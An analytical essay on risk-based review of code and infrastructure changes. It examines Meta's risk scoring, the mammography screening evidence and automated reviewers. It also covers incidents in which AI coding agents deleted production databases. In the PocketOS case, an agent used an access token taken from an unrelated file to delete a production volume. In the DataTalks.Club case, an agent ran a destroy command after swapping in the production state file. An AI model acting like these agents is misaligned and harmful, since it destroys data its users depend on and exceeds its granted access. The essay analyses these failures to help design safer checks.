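Meta first used the models to relax its code freezes, periods such as holidays when it blocks most changes. In the winter of 2023, the model held back only 16% of changes. Engineers merged 42% more changes than in the previous winter's freeze, and outages fell by 52%. This suggests that a company can let more changes through without more outages if it holds back the right ones. But the comparison covers only two winters, and any other reliability improvements Meta made that year would also have contributed. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) reports that engineers merged more than 10,000 changes during a sensitive period in 2024 "with minimal production impact". If those changes resembled the safer half in Abreu and colleagues' data, only about four would have caused incidents anyway.

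Even with a good score, reviewers look mostly at harmless changes. Of the 10% of changes that the language model rated riskiest, about one in 140 had caused an incident. The proportion would be much higher at a company with more failures. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) found that about 5% of production changes at Amazon's streaming service led to incident reports. With a score as good as Meta's, about one in five of the changes sent to reviewers there would be harmful. Reviewers would probably also catch a larger share of the harmful changes, because they would see them more often.

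The published curve applies to code, but agents also change configuration and run commands. Meta says configuration changes are another large cause of incidents and that its models of their risk are at an earlier stage. A company that uses one percentile for every kind of change therefore assumes that it can rank the risk of configuration changes as accurately as the risk of code changes.

### The detection rate that selective review needs

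Whether moving the threshold helps depends on how much better people review when they have less to review. Suppose people who review everything stop 13.6% of harmful changes, the rate for Anthropic's testers. If a company instead sends them 10% of changes, which include 60% of the harmful ones, they must stop more than 22.7% (13.6 ÷ 60) of the harmful changes they see to do better than before.

The 60% figure concerns code changes, while the 13.6% figure concerns permission prompts. Reviewers of pull requests have more time and usually more information, so they may catch more than 13.6% when they review everything. If they caught 30%, selective review would need a detection rate above 50% to do better, and if they caught more than 60%, it couldn't do better even with perfect detection.

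Using Abreu and colleagues' measured curve also changes the bar. The table assumes that total reviewing time stays the same, so reviewers have more time for each change when fewer reach them.

| Share of changes reviewed | Routing rate | Detection rate needed to match 13.6% overall | Time per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26.2% | 51.9% | 20 times as long |
| 10% | 42.3% | 32.2% | 10 times as long |
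| 10% (Meta's example) | 60% | 22.7% | 10 times as long |
| 50% | 88.5% | 15.4% | Twice as long |

Less repetition probably isn't enough to reach 22.7%, since Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Making harmful changes more common would help, but perhaps not enough. Going from 13.6% to 22.7% requires an improvement of two thirds, and in the mammogram study described earlier, the share of cancers that radiologists found was only about a quarter higher when cancer was common. Most of the gain would have to come from using the extra time well, for example by running the code or asking the people who depend on it.

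None of these studies measured how detection rises with the time spent on each change, so it is hard to say where the threshold should be. If we assume the detection rate grows with the square root of that time, then on the measured curve, reviewing 5% of changes would stop 16% of the harmful ones, reviewing 10% would stop 18%, and reviewing half would stop 17%. All three would beat reviewing everything, and the differences between them are small. If extra time made no difference, all three would do worse than reviewing everything.

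### An automated reviewer below the threshold

So far, the calculation has counted every harmful change below the threshold as missed. RADAR's language model checks most of these changes, which could considerably raise the number stopped. Suppose a company has 100 harmful changes, 60 of them above the threshold. Suppose also that people stop 30% of the harmful changes they review if they review only the changes above the threshold, and 13.6% if they review everything. An automated reviewer stops half of the harmful changes it checks, and its mistakes are unrelated to the human reviewers' mistakes.

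| Arrangement | Stopped by the automated reviewer | Stopped by people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything | 0 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| People review above the threshold | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| The same, with an automated reviewer below it | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| Automated review of everything, people above the threshold | 50 | 9 | 59 |
| Automated review of everything, people review everything | 50 | 6.8 | 56.8 |

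Adding the automated reviewer below the threshold more than doubles the total number of harmful changes stopped. The automated reviewer alone would match universal human review if it stopped 34% of the 40 harmful changes below the threshold. But the company could get most of that benefit by adding an automated reviewer while people still review every change. If the automated reviewer checks everything in both arrangements, selective human reviewers again need a detection rate above 22.7% to do better than people who review everything.

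The table also shows why the automated reviewer should check changes above the threshold. If it checks only those below, it stops 20 harmful changes instead of 50. Meta's model also comments on changes that people review.

The assumption that the mistakes are unrelated is optimistic. A harmful change gets a low score because it looks ordinary, and a language model reading the same code may also classify it as ordinary. In that case, the automated reviewer would stop a smaller share of harmful changes below the threshold than above it. A company can check this by planting faults in low-scoring changes as well as in those that already look dangerous.

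### The Swedish mammography trial

Medicine has tested selective review much more rigorously than software has. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In AI-supported screening, an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring scans.

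| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in the number of cancers found between screenings could easily be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which was its main aim. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans with AI went to one radiologist each. For every 100 women, that means about 110 readings instead of 200, a fall of 45%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the measured fall in workload as 44.2%.

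The trial is good evidence that using a risk score can reduce human review without increasing missed cancers. It doesn't support removing human review for cases below the threshold, because a radiologist still read every scan. The closest software equivalent would be a company reducing required approvals from two to one for low-risk pull requests. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a separate trial that is more similar to RADAR. In that trial, AI read the same scans as the radiologists, and AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists did.

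The routing rate in mammography is high for the cancers that radiologists find anyway and much lower for the ones they miss. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports AI scores for past scans from 1,254 women with breast cancer. The AI gave the top score to 92.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 40% of those diagnosed between screenings. Some of these may not have been visible on the scan. Still, a company that tests its risk score only on faults that reviewers caught could overestimate how well the score finds the faults they missed.

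*Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, another study of past scans, found that radiologists could have skipped the 19% of scans with the lowest risk scores without missing a cancer. If they had skipped the lowest 53%, they would have missed seven cancers, or 10.3% of the total. At Meta, the half of changes rated safest contained a similar share of the changes that caused incidents, 11.5%. A clean record with the threshold at the 25th percentile is therefore weak evidence that the 50th would be safe, because the additional changes are riskier than the ones that produced the record.

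### Where the saved attention goes

Adams and colleagues argue that automatic approval shifts people's attention to changes that need judgment. They report how long changes waited, but not how long reviewers spent reading the remaining changes or how many faults they found. The Swedish trial can't supply this evidence because, although it saved radiologists' time, scans with the top risk score got the same two readings they would have had under the standard system.

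At a company where agents keep producing more code, reviewers may have no spare attention to redirect. After the 51% rise in changes per developer at Meta, about a third of changes would have to skip review to keep each reviewer's load the same, assuming the number of reviewers grew only in line with the number of developers. The average change a person merged also had about twice as many significant lines of code as a year earlier, so if load is measured in lines, roughly two thirds would have to skip review. RADAR may have kept review from getting worse without making it more careful.

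The best evidence about attention to risky changes comes from another Meta experiment, which Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues report in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. It covered 15,794 changes that the Diff Risk Score placed in the riskiest 5%. For about half of them, chosen at random, the system assigned an additional reviewer and warned authors who tried to merge without resolving the risk. Authors could still merge if they gave a reason.

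| Effect of the extra scrutiny | Change |
|---|---|
| Changes abandoned by their authors | +13.1% |
| Changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold | +9.6% |
| Reviewers' comments | +6.2% |
| Time reviewers spent actively reading | +1.0% |
| Rejections | No detectable difference |

The warning led some authors to drop or rework their changes, and reviewers wrote more. But adding a reviewer increased reading time by only 1%, or six seconds on a ten-minute review. The case for selective review assumed that people would spend ten times as long on each change. Nobody asked Meta's reviewers to do that, and the experiment didn't free up any of their time, so it can't show what they would do with more. But it suggests that labeling a change as risky and assigning another reviewer won't increase reading time much on their own.

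Choosing a better-suited reviewer seems to help more. In a second experiment on 5,372 changes, Paraspatki and colleagues compared Meta's usual way of picking the extra reviewer with one that favoured people who had recently worked on the same code and with the same author. Total reading time rose by 10.8%. The chosen reviewers commented more, but they also accepted more changes, and again there was no detectable difference in rejections.

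Neither experiment measured incidents. A lower final risk score is encouraging, but the score is the model's estimate, and an author might be able to lower it without making the change safer. The abandoned changes could have been dangerous, or useful work that the author decided wasn't worth the trouble.

A flagged change may also go ahead without more attention. During a three-day freeze in July 2023, Meta's model held back 26% of changes, and their authors merged about a third of those after selecting an approved reason. Some of the reasons were probably good, but a company that counts every flagged change as carefully reviewed would overestimate its routing rate.

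All of these measures direct attention mainly by the likelihood of an incident rather than its impact. The score does include whether a change touches an important service, and RADAR's fixed exclusions keep some sensitive code under human review. But a company that wants reviewers to spend the saved time on high-impact actions would have to reserve it for them. It could then compare how long people spend on changes that delete data or widen access, and how many planted faults they find in those changes, before and after moving the threshold.

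## Plans that pass as low-risk on false premises

A company that reserves human review for changes that delete data or widen access must still recognise those changes. It relies on a description of the change and its own beliefs about the system, and either can be wrong. Suppose a shop's policy lets its AI agent delete test data without review. The agent proposes to delete "the test copy of the orders table", but the address in its settings belongs to the live database. The shop follows its policy and doesn't review the request, so it loses its orders.

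### Believed state and actual state

The shop's mistake comes from a mismatch between two things:

risk class = policy applied to the described action and the *believed* state of the system

harm = effect of the action that runs on the *actual* state of the system

A good policy classifies a change's risk for the system state the plan assumes, so the class is useful only if that state matches the actual one. A better risk score doesn't solve this, because a model that reads a change's title, test plan and code, as Meta's does, will usually score the change as if its stated premises were true. Lowering the threshold for human review helps only if the reviewer checks those premises.

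A false premise can also get past a human reviewer. If nothing used the orders column, the reviewer would be right to approve deleting it. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) gives a similar example from David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. An AI assistant there wrote code that looked valid but relied on faulty assumptions about the company's systems. Loker said the code might have passed a quick review and would have taken down the production database.

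### Why a second reader adds little

Suppose a company's agents submit 1,000 plans a year to delete storage volumes, each described as an unused test copy. The description is correct for 990 volumes, but the other ten hold production data. All the plans read alike, so a reviewer who sees only the text can't tell the dangerous ones from the safe ones.

| Check | Dangerous plans stopped, of 10 | Safe plans stopped, of 990 |
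|---|---|---|
| One reader, who objects to 5% of plans | 0.5 | 50 |
| Two readers, who each object to 5% independently | 1 | 97 |
| A lookup in the live system that recognises nine in ten production volumes | 9 | 0 |

The second reader stops one more dangerous plan every two years and holds up about 47 more safe plans every year. Even that estimate is generous, because real readers would tend to object to the same plans. The lookup and the colleague who remembers the tax report do better because each adds a fact that the plan doesn't contain.

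Adding AI reviewers has the same limitation, and models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. They did so more often when both models were more accurate, came from the same developer, or had the same base architecture. If a company upgrades its reviewing model, the new one may therefore miss fewer errors but share a larger proportion of its remaining mistakes with the agent.

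Using a different kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated grader. The language models repeated nearly all of one such grader's confident errors, even at higher effort settings.

Comparing answers for contradictions can expose some errors, since a claim and its opposite can't both be true. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that this fails when models share an internally consistent error. Plans built on one false premise are often consistent. If nothing used the orders column, for example, deleting it would be safe and no one would need a warning. These three papers show that shared errors are common among models, but none of them tested change approval, so they don't measure how often a reviewing model would accept an agent's false premise.

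### DataTalks.Club and the swapped state file

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses on data and machine learning, and teaches the infrastructure tool Terraform. In February 2026, Grigorev let Claude Code clean up some duplicate cloud resources, and it deleted the courses' production database. Grigorev described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* and in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

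Terraform builds cloud infrastructure from written descriptions and keeps a state file, which lists the live resources it manages. Its "plan" command shows what would change, "apply" makes the changes, and "destroy" deletes every resource listed in the state file. The resources that "destroy" deletes therefore depend on which state file is in the folder.

Grigorev was adding a new website to the Terraform project that already ran the course platform. Claude had advised keeping the two sites separate, but sharing would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and planned to build all of it again. The plan listed about 100 new resources, but Grigorev had expected five or six. Claude Code was running without permission prompts and had started creating them before Grigorev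 worked out what was wrong.

Grigorev stopped it, learned the reason, and told the agent to delete only the new duplicates, leave production alone and show a list first. During the clean-up, Grigorev copied over an archive of the old Terraform folder and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the one describing production. It then proposed removing the remaining duplicates with "destroy", because Terraform had created them and this would be cleaner. Grigorev thought this "looked logical" and didn't stop it.

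| Moment | What was visible | What Grigorev did |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work began | Claude's advice to keep the projects separate | Overruled it |
| First plan | About 100 new resources instead of five or six | Stopped the run and asked why |
| Archive unpacked | The agent's own step, and a state file that now listed production | Didn't notice |
| Destroy proposed | The command and a sensible reason for it | Let it run |
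| Afterwards | The course website was down | Checked the AWS console and found the database gone |

Inattention was only part of the problem. Grigorev knew Terraform well, was watching, and had already stopped one bad run that evening. The reason for using "destroy" was also sound, and approving it would have been right, until the agent unpacked the archive. After that, approving the same command would have been disastrous.

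Grigorev said that someone working by hand would not have unpacked the production state file into that folder and then run "destroy". Like the monitoring operators Bainbridge described, Grigorev had lost track of the system's state because the agent had unpacked the file.

Grigorev also wrongly believed that the nightly backups would survive, but AWS had deleted them along with the database. Its support staff found a copy that customers couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows of students' answers.

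### PocketOS and the staging volume

PocketOS makes reservation software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single request. Nine seconds later, the production database was gone, along with the backups stored with it. Aquino (2026) adds in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that the volume had the same name in staging and production.

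Crane, the founder of PocketOS, also misunderstood the token, which PocketOS had created to manage web domains without knowing that it could delete volumes. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens. Railway's Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process of creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

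Railway's rules also made it easy to believe, wrongly, that any deleted volume could be recovered. A volume deleted through its dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, but a deletion through its programming interface (API) took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that the 48-hour window covered only dashboard deletions.

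When Crane wrote the post, the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old, and rental companies were facing customers whose bookings had disappeared. But on 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Railway keeps separate disaster backups, and it has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

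The post became famous for the agent's "confession". When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had broken its own safety rules. The model generated this account after the event, in reply to a question that implied wrongdoing, and with the rules available to quote. A model can write an equally fluent account whether or not it matches the process that produced the action. The request itself, the staging task and the shared volume name are better evidence. Together they make it likely that the agent was acting as if the volume belonged only to staging, but they can't rule out other explanations, such as the agent never distinguishing the two environments.

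### Amazon's outdated wiki and the Kiro interruption

Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early March 2026, which prompted the disputed sign-off rule. Amazon said one of them involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon considers the cause unrelated to AI, and says its systems allowed an engineering team's error to have a broader impact than it should have.

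An old wiki page may have been correct when someone wrote it. A person who opens the page might notice its date or an unfamiliar system name, but a summary can leave out both and present the information as current. A senior engineer asked to approve the change would have seen the same advice, and could have objected only if they knew the page was out of date. Amazon hasn't published the advice or the resulting change, so outsiders can't tell how easy the error was to catch. Showing the source's age beside the advice would at least have given the engineer a reason to check.

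The Financial Times and Amazon disagree about the December 2025 interruption that led AWS to tighten its approval requirements. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it chose to delete and recreate an environment. The newspaper reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval.

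Amazon said the event was brief and extremely limited, affecting one cost-reporting service in one region. It blamed a misconfigured role that could have caused the same problem with any tool, and told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that Kiro had deleted a production environment.

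The two accounts are partly compatible, because an agent could have chosen a destructive action and a misconfigured role could have let it succeed. On Amazon's account, the false premise was that the role allowed less access than it did. A company that believed this would underestimate the risk of everything the agent did under the role.

### Two precedents without AI

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024, it sent out a configuration update that crashed more than 8.5 million Windows systems, according to The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering CrowdStrike post mortem suggests testing lessons learned*. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that couldn't repair computers that had already crashed.

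The update contained patterns for the software to look for, and an automated validator checked it before release. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a definitions file listed 21 inputs for this type of pattern, while the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. The validator checked patterns against that file, so it approved one that needed the 21st input. Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing input.

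CrowdStrike had released four earlier patterns of this type without trouble, but all of them accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. The tests did not make the program read it either. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company based its decision to release the July update on tests from March, trust in the validator and those earlier successes. Four successes would have met some universities' requirement for treating a procedure as a pre-approved standard change.

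The update also went through a lighter process than its possible impact warranted. CrowdStrike released new program code in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Pattern updates had neither protection because CrowdStrike classed them as configuration data rather than code. The classification was accurate, but the program that read the file ran in a part of Windows where one error can crash the whole computer.

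A faulty deletion request at Atlassian, which makes project management software, passed even more checks (Atlassian, 2022). The company wanted to delete an old app from its customers' sites, but the team requesting the deletion supplied the IDs of entire sites instead of the app's IDs. The deletion system accepted either kind without a warning. Peer reviewers checked which function the script called and how, but not what the IDs referred to. A test in staging couldn't reveal the mistake because the IDs didn't exist there.

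Atlassian then ran the script on 30 real sites. It worked because someone had collected those sites' IDs before the misunderstanding. The next run deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes. Monitoring raised no alarm because the sites went through a standard deletion process. Some of the 775 affected customers waited up to 14 days to get their sites back, though none lost more than five minutes of data.

### Wrong class, false premise or no gate

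These incidents involve three kinds of failure. A policy can assign a change too low a risk class even when everyone has the facts right. A person or program can review the change and approve it on a false premise. Or the action may run without passing through any check that could have blocked it.

| Incident | How the change got through | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | False premise | The state file lists only duplicates |
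| Atlassian | False premise | The IDs refer to an app |
| Amazon's wiki | False premise, on Amazon's account | The wiki is current |
| CrowdStrike | Wrong class and false premise | The program supplies 21 inputs |
| PocketOS | No gate | The volume belongs only to staging (probably) |
| Kiro | No gate, on the Financial Times's account | The role has narrower permissions (on Amazon's account) |

These categories overlap somewhat. DataTalks.Club had no formal gate either, because Grigorev had turned off the prompts, but a person who could have stopped the command saw it and agreed with it. That person would probably have approved it if prompted.

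Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. CrowdStrike could correct the risk class of its pattern updates by releasing them in stages, as it now does. PocketOS needed a token that couldn't delete volumes, since an approval rule has no effect on a request that bypasses it. Atlassian needed a check of what the IDs referred to. Neither of the other remedies would have been enough, since it had already used peer review, a staging test and a trial on 30 sites.

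These incidents became public because they were spectacular or embarrassing, so they can't show how common each kind of failure is. Companies rarely write public reports about a false premise that someone caught in time.

### Checks that test the premise

A premise check tests whether a belief behind the plan matches the system the plan will affect. The assessments below of what a check would have found rely on hindsight, because the causes of the incidents are now known. They exclude Amazon's two incidents because too little about them is public.

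| Check | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS | Atlassian | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the target's identity from the live system | Caught | Probably caught | Caught | Missed |
| Preview the effects | Caught, if someone read it | Probably caught | Caught | Caught, on a test computer |
| Count the deletions | Possibly caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Look for dependants | Caught | Probably caught | Caught | Missed |
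| Recheck at execution | Caught | Missed | Probably caught | Caught |

**Reading the target's identity** means querying the live system to find out what an ID or address refers to, instead of trusting a name or description. At Atlassian, one query per ID would have shown that the script was about to delete sites. At DataTalks.Club, the duplicates were about an hour old, while the real database held two and a half years of coursework, so a rule against deleting anything created before that evening would have protected the database. At PocketOS, the volume's name didn't help, but looking up its ID should have shown a connection to production. The check doesn't help when the target is right but the content is wrong, as at CrowdStrike.

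Terraform can preview a destroy command, and at DataTalks.Club the preview would have listed the production database. Grigorev now has the agent generate a plan, reads it and runs the commands by hand. That is practical for one person with one platform, but at a large company the preview would be one more long document for a tired reviewer. A program could compare the preview with a list of resources that the agent may delete.

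A preview can also rest on the false premise. Terraform's first plan that evening was wrong because the state file was missing, and Grigorev noticed only because it listed 100 resources when he expected five or six. If the file had been a week old instead of missing, the plan might have looked normal. A list of changes would not have caught the fault in CrowdStrike's update, which needed a trial run. The validator only compared it with the definitions, but loading the update on one computer with the real program would have crashed that computer.

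**Counting deletions** is easy and needs no judgment, but it catches only mistakes that change the number. A limit might have stopped the destroy command, because the agent had already removed some of the duplicates and the production state file probably listed more resources than the duplicates that were left. A limit would not have helped PocketOS, which lost everything in one deletion, or Atlassian, whose script deleted as many items as its list contained, but of the wrong kind. Counting affected customers or stored records would work better than counting commands.

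**Looking for dependants** means checking who or what still uses the target. Salesforce's *Safety and guardrails* includes sample instructions for an agent that, before deleting a record, counts the other records that depend on it. Recent activity can also reveal connections that no one documented. For example, a database still handling requests from a live website is plainly not a leftover duplicate.

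The same check should cover backups, since Grigorev and Crane both counted on copies that disappeared with the original. It should confirm that a backup can be restored, not just that it exists. Grigorev now restores a copy every night and runs a query on it. Because a restore test passes even if the backup would be deleted with the database, Grigorev also keeps copies outside both the database and Terraform. An independent backup would have shortened the recovery, though it wouldn't have prevented either deletion.

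**Rechecking at execution** deals with premises that stop being true after approval. The system records the relevant facts when someone approves a plan, and blocks the plan if those facts have changed. At DataTalks.Club, a fingerprint of the state file (a short code calculated from its contents) would have changed when the agent unpacked the archive. Terraform won't apply a saved plan if the state has changed since the plan was made, but the agent ran a fresh destroy command instead of applying a saved plan. At Atlassian, the approval would have had to cover both the script and the list of IDs, so that a new list required a new check.

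CrowdStrike's repairs include a check of this kind. The program now confirms that it has as many inputs as an update expects before it reads them, so a mismatch no longer crashes the computer. Software vendors have started to advertise similar features for databases. Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* advertises migrations that verify every step, but checking that a step ran correctly doesn't show that it was a good idea.

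### Where a premise check has to run

A premise check has to take its facts from a different source than the plan did. CrowdStrike's validator was a premise check, but it checked the update against the definitions file instead of the program that would read it. Likewise, an agent that reports confirming that a volume is unused may have read the same mistaken label twice. The company should therefore have a separate program run the query and attach the raw result to the request.

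The check also has to run before the policy assigns a class. If the company checks premises only for high-risk changes, it will skip the deletion that needs the check, the one labelled "test". Reading an ID or a creation date takes seconds and doesn't tire anyone, so the company can do it for every deletion, including those that no person will review. When an answer contradicts the plan, the change should go to a person along with the contradiction, so that the reviewer has something specific to investigate.

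The check must also be where the agent can't bypass it. Even if Cursor had checked every command in PocketOS's staging environment, that would not have affected a request sent directly to Railway with a borrowed token. Only Railway could have enforced a check on that request. Grigorev concluded in the interview that the agent shouldn't have access to the production database.

Most of these checks would pass for the shop's orders column. A database lookup would show that it is the right column, the preview would show one deletion, and nothing would change between approval and execution. A search of the past week's queries would probably find no use of the column, because the tax report runs only once a month. No database query would reveal that an auditor has asked the company to keep the records, so the shop would need to record that request where a program can find it, or send the plan to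 someone who knows about the request.
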